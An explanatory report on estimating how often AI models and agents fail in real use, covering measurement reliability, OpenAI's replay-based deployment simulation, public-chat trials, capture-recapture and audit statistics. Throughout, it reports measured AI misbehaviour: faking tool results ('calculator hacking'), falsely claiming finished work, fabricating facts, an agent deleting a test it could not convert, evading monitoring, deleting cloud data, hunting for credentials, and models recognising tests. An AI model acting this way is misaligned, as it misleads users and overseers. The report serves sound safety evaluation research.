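With a true correlation of 0.8, a laboratory reliability of 0.9 and a field reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.36 = 0.48. The unreliable field data are the main reason for the low figure, but an analyst might blame the test and call it a mediocre predictor. Even a perfect test with no noise could not achieve a correlation above √0.4, or about 0.63, with this field measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the same ceiling in psychological measurement.

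Reliability can easily be low when failures are uncommon. Suppose agents' true field failure rates average 5% and typically differ from that average by one percentage point. With about 320 observed tasks per agent, chance variation alone would lower reliability to about 0.4. Reaching 0.9 would take about 4,300 tasks per agent.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction that divides the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. Here, 0.48 / 0.6 gives the true correlation of 0.8. But if the analyst underestimates the field reliability at 0.2, the result is 1.13, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied the correction to two scores for training images and got values above 1 in 70 of 100 image categories.

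The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. *Measured or Real?* warns that errors from the same run can be correlated and inflate the result. If one grader labels both laboratory and field sessions and tends to mark short answers as failures, agents that write briefly will have high failure rates in both. The laboratory test will then seem to predict field failures better than it does, because both sets of labels partly reflect the grader's habits.

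Reducing noise doesn't help if a measure captures the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a program that checks whether an answer to "What is the capital of France?" contains the word "Paris". The program always gives the same result for the same answer, but it marks "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct.

A small number of agents adds further uncertainty. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which teams' agents took a public test and then a hidden one. For planning tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams. For tasks that required carrying out the work, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. The 95% interval for that second figure runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderately useful public test could have produced the same result, and Patel and colleagues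 call the finding only suggestive. Neither correlation measures how well a ranking carries over to real use, because both rankings came from tests.

### Chosen tasks and human help

Laboratory tests often leave an agent to work alone on tasks that researchers picked. In real use, people decide what to delegate and often step in when something goes wrong, so the failure rate can differ even if the agent behaves the same way. Suppose an agent working alone fails 5% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 27.5%. If 90% of the tasks that users assign are easy, the rate falls to 9.5%, and if users also rescue 60% of the failing tasks, it falls to 3.8%.

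Suppose a better model halves both failure rates, to 2.5% and 25%. Users respond by giving it more hard tasks, which now make up 40% of the total, and they rescue the same proportion of failures as before. The field failure rate rises to 4.6%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

Two widely discussed figures from early 2026 show how hard it is to compare an agent's abilities with its supervised use. METR (2026) put the "50% time horizon" of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes. In February, Anthropic reported that the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds and that only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The gap between these figures does not by itself show that agents in real use manage only a small fraction of what they can do in the laboratory.

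METR's figure is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, while Anthropic's is the time between Claude starting work and stopping, whether or not the work was any good. METR points out that models are usually much faster than people when they succeed. An agent that worked ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in half an hour and add a 30-minute turn to Claude Code's data. A faster model would therefore shorten the turns without being less capable.

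People also affect how long a turn lasts. A turn ends when Claude finishes, when the user interrupts or when Claude asks a question. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A user may break a five-hour job into twenty requests and check each result. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and well defined, and none involves interaction with a person.

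METR's estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 later in January, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but METR still considered the interval very wide. The estimate also varies greatly by type of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

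Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and says in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across them. But it also says in the main text that, together, they suggest users give models less freedom than the models can handle. The same study has better evidence for this view. The length of the longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and it rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust played a part. But the turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so changes in who was using the product may explain some of both the rise and the fall.

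A fair comparison would have the same level of human supervision in the laboratory and the field. Researchers could let people supervise the agent in the laboratory test, or compare a test of an unattended agent with unsupervised field runs. They would also need to record when people stepped in, because a task that a user rescued ends in success even though the agent would have failed alone.

### Which way each distortion pushes

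The direction of the error is predictable for only some of these distortions.

| Distortion | How the test looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix the faults that the test catches | Worse | The field contains mainly the faults that it missed |
| Independent noise in either measure | Worse | Noise weakens the correlation |
| The same grader makes similar mistakes in both settings | Better | The two measures agree for the wrong reason |
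| The analyst combines easy and hard tasks | Better | The test gets credit for recognising difficult tasks |
| Some kinds of failure are likelier to reach the dataset | Either | The records favour tests of dramatic failures over tests of silent ones |
| The grader mislabels sessions | Either | False alarms inflate a low field rate, which helps a test that predicts too many failures and hurts an accurate one |
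| The laboratory and the field use different units | Either | Sampling calls can raise or lower the measured failure rate |
| Users choose the tasks and step in | Either | An accurate test of an agent working alone looks too pessimistic, while one that is too optimistic may look accurate |

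## Predicting field failure rates by replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids several of these distortions. It tests a new model on randomly sampled conversations that real users had with an older one, so the users chose the tasks. The same graders label replies before and after release. Williams and colleagues used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the predictions with what the model did. Their study is probably the best direct test so far of whether a laboratory measurement predicts behaviour in the field.

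### From an old conversation to a prediction

Suppose a traveller asks ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.2, for the cheapest flight from London to Paris. She gets a fare, then asks what three tickets would cost. To find out how GPT-5.4 would have handled her second question, the researchers take five steps:

1. They draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. If they draw the traveller's second question, they keep the conversation up to that point, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
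2. GPT-5.4 answers the question in an environment meant to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The researchers fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the prediction.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

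GPT-5.4 might use its browser tool to multiply the fare by three while acting as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. If the grader flags this in 20 of 100,000 replayed replies, the predicted field rate is 20 per 100,000.

The method needs no separate estimate of how common each condition is. Each kind of prefix is a condition c in the earlier formula. Because prefixes are sampled at random, each kind appears about as often as it did in real use, which gives P(c). The new model's replies give P(failure | c). The prediction will be wrong if users ask the new model different questions, or if the replay environment differs from ChatGPT.

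The simulation stops after one reply. If GPT-5.4 gave the wrong total, the traveller might object and the model might make things worse, but the data would include neither. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Their rates are per reply because they sample messages rather than conversations.

### Which conversations the test covers

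The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study checked its predictions against the other 700,000, which come from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use in March. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend on the model. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to have finished a task.

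All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats and conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out conversations with file attachments, because their software couldn't process them.

These exclusions remove most agents. A travel company's booking agent would reach the model through the API and a programmer's agent through Codex, so neither could appear in the main test. The remaining data is mostly chat, in which the model sometimes uses a tool such as a browser. None of the 20 categories covers simply failing to do the task, so a double booking would count only if the model misrepresented what it had done. The main results therefore concern a chatbot's conduct, and the evidence on agents comes from a separate experiment with Codex.

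### How blind the predictions were

The team publicly registered its first GPT-5.4 predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main analysis uses these April predictions. The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

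The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler prediction methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The set covers nine of the 20 categories, and OpenAI reports results on it when it releases a model. The other method assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will occur at the same rate as with the previous model.

### Where the simulation succeeded

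The simplest question for a release decision is whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common. In the nine categories that the hard prompts cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by at least that much.

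Hard prompts, which once made an older model fail, are a poor sample of what people ask, so they can wrongly predict whether failures will rise or fall in real use. In the violent wrongdoing category, which covers helping with violent crime, unsafe replies to hard prompts rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1. In real use, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, and the replayed conversations also predicted a fall.

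The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on one category. No model gave an unsafe reply to any hard prompt about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong all three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. When small changes count as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

The predicted rates also followed the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 predictions, 20 for each of three releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

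A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible method will rank them roughly right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both methods.

### Where it failed

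The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, and the results don't support it. The formal test scored each prediction by how improbable it made the real count. If K of N real replies showed a behaviour and the predicted rate was p, the score is:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and on average the true rate gets the lowest score. The simulation scored better than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The rates for six of the categories, per 100,000 replies, show why.

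| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming work is complete when it isn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

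The simulation did well on the first row, misstated or invented tool results, which is one of the categories closest to agent work. The rate tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. But the score gives most weight to large errors on common behaviours, so the error on fabricated facts cancelled that gain, and calculator hacking left the average worse overall.

The worst prediction in the GPT-5.4 study was for calculator hacking. The simulation's rate was about 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the behaviour became three times as common. Chance can't explain an error of that size, because in 200,000 replies the predicted rate would give about three cases and the real rate about 70. Williams and colleagues accept that errors like this limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

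They also point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. That is a fair argument for the method, since reusing old rates can never warn of a change. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting the categories that did change guarantees that the old rates are off by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's summary and The Decoder's press account, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, both report the advantage in those categories and omit the overall result.

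The simulation's advantage over hard prompts is also less certain than it looks from the headline figures. The table gives p-values for the formal tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation were no better than the method it was compared with.

| Version of the analysis | Against unchanged rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
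| Predictions of 20 April, with the updated pipeline | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the team corrected two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One error had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team found both errors after seeing the outcomes, and says the final figure for hard prompts should not count as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The predictions made before release did not convincingly beat either rival.

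The same graders also produced both the predicted and the real rates, so their false alarms make the two agree better than they should.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did well, but the evidence is thin. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more, and its audit of the real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The only known case to test the audit on is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran that check, and it was fairly common.

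### Splitting the error

A wrong prediction may mean that users changed what they asked or that the replay environment was unrealistic. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations once they had them. This gave them three rates to compare:

| Rate | Source of the conversations | Where GPT-5.4 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | GPT-5.2's users | Replay environment |
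| Same-model replay | GPT-5.4's users | Replay environment |
| Real rate | GPT-5.4's users | ChatGPT |

Only the conversations differ between the prediction and the same-model replay, and only the environment differs between the same-model replay and the real rate. The total error is the product of the two, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel:

prediction / real rate = (prediction / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / real rate)

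The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this but report no new forecast made with the corrected software.

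If they are right, much of the error is an engineering problem. Error from changes in what users ask is harder to fix, and it arises even when the model stays the same. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks. The team drew prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent conversations would have been better.

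Even recent conversations can't contain requests that nobody has made yet. If a new version of ChatGPT could book flights for the first time, the old logs would contain no booking requests to replay. The four models in the study were similar enough that this problem hardly arose, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work for a much more capable model.

### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

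A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. To measure this, the team gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 98.9–100% of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests, some public and some private, included tests of coding and mathematics and others designed to provoke scheming or cheating.

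The copy's written reasoning suggests it relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the acting model's reasoning for thoughts about being tested. Mentions of being in an alignment test appeared in 1.2–26.8% of alignment test runs, against 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored appeared in 0.84–76% of traditional test runs, against 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. A monitor also judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in the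 alignment tests than in the replays.

This is the method's clearest advantage over traditional tests, but GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model reads replies that an older model wrote, and might notice that they don't sound like its own. Measures that rely on the model's reasoning also miss any suspicion it doesn't write down.

### Simulating the tools

Replay is much harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and each may depend on files or services that have since changed. Restoring all of these to their earlier state is often impossible. Running an unreleased model on live systems would be dangerous, because it might leak data or delete files.

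Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees, drawn at random from those for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn, and GPT-5.4 also acted as the tool simulator. The simulator had four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. If the call is similar, it can adapt the result.
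- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy in an isolated container, as long as they need no network or other outside system.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** Examples from other sessions show what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

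To measure realism, the team showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two versions of its last turn, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about what random guessing would give. Each aid tested separately also appeared to help.

That is a large improvement, but it shows only that this judge couldn't tell the difference. The judge and the simulator used the same model, which may fail to detect patterns typical of its own output, although the team improved both sets of instructions over eight rounds. Convincing transcripts can also give the wrong failure rate. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, where the rates of misaligned behaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about" within the error bars of the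 real ones. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives predictions but doesn't compare them with the model's later behaviour.

OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for Sol. However, Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. The comparison is fair because both models faced the same tasks, but OpenAI published the card on the day of release and so could not check either rate against Astra's real use. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about its internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

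The replay was also less convincing this time. A judge based on Sol mistook the simulated turn for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives the comparison with the original sessions less weight because several models had produced them. It also found almost identical rates of reasoning about grading and monitoring in real and replayed traffic. Among tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

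That last check covers only awareness the model stated, and OpenAI's tests found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests without saying so, and reports OpenAI's finding that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows even more signs of awareness. The reassuring figures for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for current models.

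### What replay shows about faulty tools

Unlike a perturbation test, replay could keep tool faults roughly as common as they were in real use. If a service timed out in the original session, the simulator can reproduce the timeout. Williams and colleagues think this may be important, since unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

Their results don't show that the simulator handles such faults correctly. The judge compared whole turns, most of which may have contained no fault, so a simulator that never produced a timeout might still have been mistaken for real nearly half the time. The researchers report no separate figures for sessions in which a tool failed. They say the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, and two models can easily act differently after a fault. If the old model gave up after a timeout and the new one retries,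 the simulator has to invent what happens next.

The double booking shows how hard that can be. To reproduce it, the simulator would have to record a booking that went through even though the agent never received the reply, then let the retry create a second one. A container can track changes to code but can't do the same for an airline's reservation system, and read-only access to that system won't show the effects of a booking that nobody actually made. The graders would also have to check the final state of the reservations, whereas OpenAI's graders looked for misconduct in the transcript.

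*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar boundary in simulated tests of customer service agents at Nubank, a digital bank. The agent under test used the live system's tool definitions, but tools that depend on stored data returned synthetic responses in the right format. The simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they reached customers. The simulation deliberately stops at the tool boundary, so it can check whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order, but not what the bank's systems would have done with the requests. Nubank still relies on live results to decide what to release.

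OpenAI also runs a conventional test with a faulty tool. It gives a model a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final answer doesn't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Like perturbation tests in general, this test measures a conditional failure rate, in this case the rate when search is unavailable. OpenAI doesn't report how often search is unavailable in real use, or whether users see the same tenfold difference when it is. Comparing the test's results with replayed and real sessions in which search had failed would check the test directly, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

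### What outsiders can do with public chats

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For each of three models, the team generated new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehavior rates the graders found with the real rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

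That is a surprisingly good result for chats that were two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll describe the trial in more detail and add two older models. They found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use. The predictions are still rough, with a margin of error of a factor of about 11 in either direction needed to cover 95% of them.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which makes some kinds of dishonesty hard to recognise. In the three-model comparison, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was larger for some behaviours than others, and in Sheahan and Carroll's larger set the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

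The method did much worse on agent-related behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including false claims of completed work, invented tool results and calculator hacking. The raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This figure compares two groups of errors, so it doesn't mean that the predictions were off by a factor of 37. Raw ratios can become enormous when a sample contains almost no cases of a behaviour, but the six categories also did significantly worse on a score that allows for small samples. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it contains few of the situations in which these failures arise. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much rarer than in Codex, so the test provides little evidence of how well WildChat would predict failure rates for a full coding agent.

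Public chats allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their private logs. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri tests for rare, serious misconduct, while WildChat is full of ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may partly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Neither ranking has been checked against the other companies' real traffic.

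For agents, public coding sessions might be a better starting point. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Zhang did not replay any of the sessions, but SWE-chat's come from public projects, so outsiders could often rebuild the code as it stood at the time. That would give a tool simulator at least one of the aids that OpenAI's simulator had.

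Researchers would still need real failure rates to compare with their predictions. Sheahan and Carroll could tell where WildChat works and where it doesn't only because they had OpenAI's private figures. As of December 2026, no other model developer appears to have published a comparable test on its own traffic.

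## Ways to correct for missing reports

Analysts who don't have a provider's real failure rates must estimate how many failures are missing from their records. The basic method is to divide the number of records by the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a failure reaches the dataset. For example, 50 records represent about 1,000 failures if that chance is one in 20. The inclusion probability is hard to determine, though, and if it is one in 200, the same 50 records represent about 10,000 failures.

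Sometimes a survey can supply the share of cases that are reported. Mengesha and colleagues discuss complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which rose from about 42,000 in 2024 to 62,000 in 2025. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud, or roughly one in 20, said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Multiplying the FBI complaints by 20 gives about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. But the surveys are old, and people's willingness to complain may have changed. If the share who complained had risen from 4.8% to 7.1% between 2024 and 2025, the number of victims would have stayed the same.

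### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to build two estimates from whatever public data exist, one of how often harm occurred and one of how many opportunities there were for it. Their main example covers conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It asks in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The calculation has three steps:

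1. They estimate the number of US users from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI chatbots and the share of its users who live in the US. Across all chatbots, weekly US users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to all chatbots gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
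3. From OpenAI's test results, they estimate that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these shares month by month gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm per exposure therefore fell from 2.4/4 = 0.60 to 4/12 = 0.33, about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper misprints this ratio as 3/1.7. It should be 1.67/3, because harm grew by a factor of 1.67 and exposure by a factor of 3.) The number of harmful conversations rose, but any given conversation about self-harm became less likely to be harmful.

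The incident databases contain only a handful of individual cases. In the AI Incident Database, for example, the number rose from two in 2024 to six in 2025. Most of these involve actual suicide or self-harm, which is much rarer than a bad response. But someone who had only the databases would see cases triple and might conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. These error factors are rough guesses. Simulating many combinations of errors gives a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" (exposure rose and harm per exposure fell), 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". Under the same assumptions, the 95% range for the ratio of 0.56 runs from about 0.18 to 1.7, so harm per exposure may have risen.

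The method's weakest assumption is the share of bad responses. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed 60%, and the improvement in 2025 comes entirely from the lower shares that followed. OpenAI measured those shares on "challenging" conversations, which may go wrong more often than ordinary ones, and the calculation applies them to every other company's chatbot. An error in the number of users matters less because it affects both harm and exposure, so it largely cancels in the ratio. A similar estimate for booking agents would need someone to publish both the number of bookings attempted and a failure rate.

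### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Suppose two databases list 100 and 80 agent failures from the same period, with 20 failures in common. The first database contains a quarter of the failures in the second (20 of 80). If it also contains a quarter of all failures, the total is about 400:

estimated total = (list 1 × list 2) / overlap = (100 × 80) / 20 = 400

Together the lists contain 160 different failures, so about 240 are in neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by tagging some animals and counting how many tagged ones are in a later catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that software engineers have used it to estimate the number of faults in a large codebase.

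The calculation assumes that a failure's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. Databases that rely on the same news break this assumption. Suppose there were 1,000 failures, of which the press covered 200. One database picks up half of the covered failures and the other picks up 40%, independently of each other. The lists again contain 100 and 80 failures, but now they share 40. The estimate is therefore 100 × 80 / 40 = 200, which includes only the failures the press covered and misses the other 800. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so an estimate from those two would almost certainly be too low.

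Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If an analyst fails to recognise 10 of the 20 shared failures because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate doubles to 800. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the duplicates they found to estimate what their registry is missing, because their sources overlap and are not random samples.

Correcting for missing reports works better with lists that have different origins. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) compares several reporting systems to estimate deaths that none of them recorded. It groups incidents, for example by period or region, which helps when the chance of being recorded differs between groups.

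*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies the method to gaps in an agent's logs. It counts missing actions rather than failures, but a missing action may be the failure, as when an agent makes a second booking that its log doesn't show. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and shut down the log-forwarding programs for 15 to 45 seconds. A separate ledger, which the estimate did not use, held the true number of actions. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared only in that ledger.

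One list combined two ordinary activity logs. The other came from the final state of the environment, such as changed records and sent messages, so it misses any change that a later action overwrote. If 160 actions are in both lists, 100 only in the activity logs and 40 only in the final state, then an estimated 40 × 100 / 160 = 25 are in neither, which brings the estimated total to 325.

The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. When Theodoro compared only the two activity logs and ignored the final state, the interval contained the true total in only 10 runs. That estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, because the same outage had removed the same actions from both logs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, most of them apparently because the laptop went to sleep or was low on battery. Counting all 23 as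 misses lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs lost actions at random, about 95% of intervals contained the true total. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that couldn't be seen in the final state, only 19% of intervals contained it, though they were barely wider. An analyst has to know how a system writes and forwards its logs before trusting the estimate. Theodoro's results come from one test system with no live users and nobody trying to hide anything.

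### Random audits

A random audit produces a list of failures that is independent of complaints, because whether a user complained doesn't affect which sessions reviewers read. If reviewers find 80 failures and users had complained about 20 of them, complaints cover about a quarter of all failures.

Since most sessions go well, a purely random audit wastes much of the reviewers' time. They can read suspicious sessions more often if they weight the results, as in the audits that Ameur and colleagues prefer. Suppose a monitor marks 2,000 of 100,000 sessions as suspicious:

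| | Suspicious sessions | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Read by reviewers | 500 (1 in 4) | 980 (1 in 100) |
| Failures found | 50 | 2 |
| Weight of each failure | 4 | 100 |
| Estimated failures | 200 | 200 |

The estimated failure rate is 400 in 100,000, or 0.4%. Without the weights, it would be 52 out of 1,480, or 3.5%, almost nine times too high.

Half of the estimate depends on two failures. The 95% interval for the number of failures among the other sessions runs from about 24 to 720. If the aim were only to measure the overall rate, the reviewers should have used about 1,300 of their 1,480 readings on sessions that looked fine. Reviewers who read more of the suspicious sessions will find more failures to study, but will learn little about how many the monitor missed.

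The weights work only if every session could have been chosen, so they can't correct for sessions that a provider never stored. Reviewers must also be able to recognise a failure from the trace, which they can't do for a double booking that appears only in the airline's records.

Reweighting is also impossible when nobody knows the chances of selection, as with OpenAI's set of hard prompts that once made its models misbehave. Williams and colleagues tried calibration instead. For each kind of misbehaviour, they fitted a line relating earlier models' results on the hard prompts to those models' real rates, and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Replaying randomly chosen conversations predicted the rate better than calibration in six of nine categories. Calibration assumes that the old relationship still holds for the new model, and they had only three earlier models to fit.

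### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no failures still sets a limit on how common they are. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions are all free of failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 300 clean sessions, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 clean sessions.

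That limit assumes that the reviewers or graders notice every failure. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises to 3/(0.6 × n), or 5/n. Williams and colleagues' threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour, about 3 per 100,000, is about seven times the simple limit for 700,000 conversations. The formula gives the same figure for an audit of that size that catches one case in seven.

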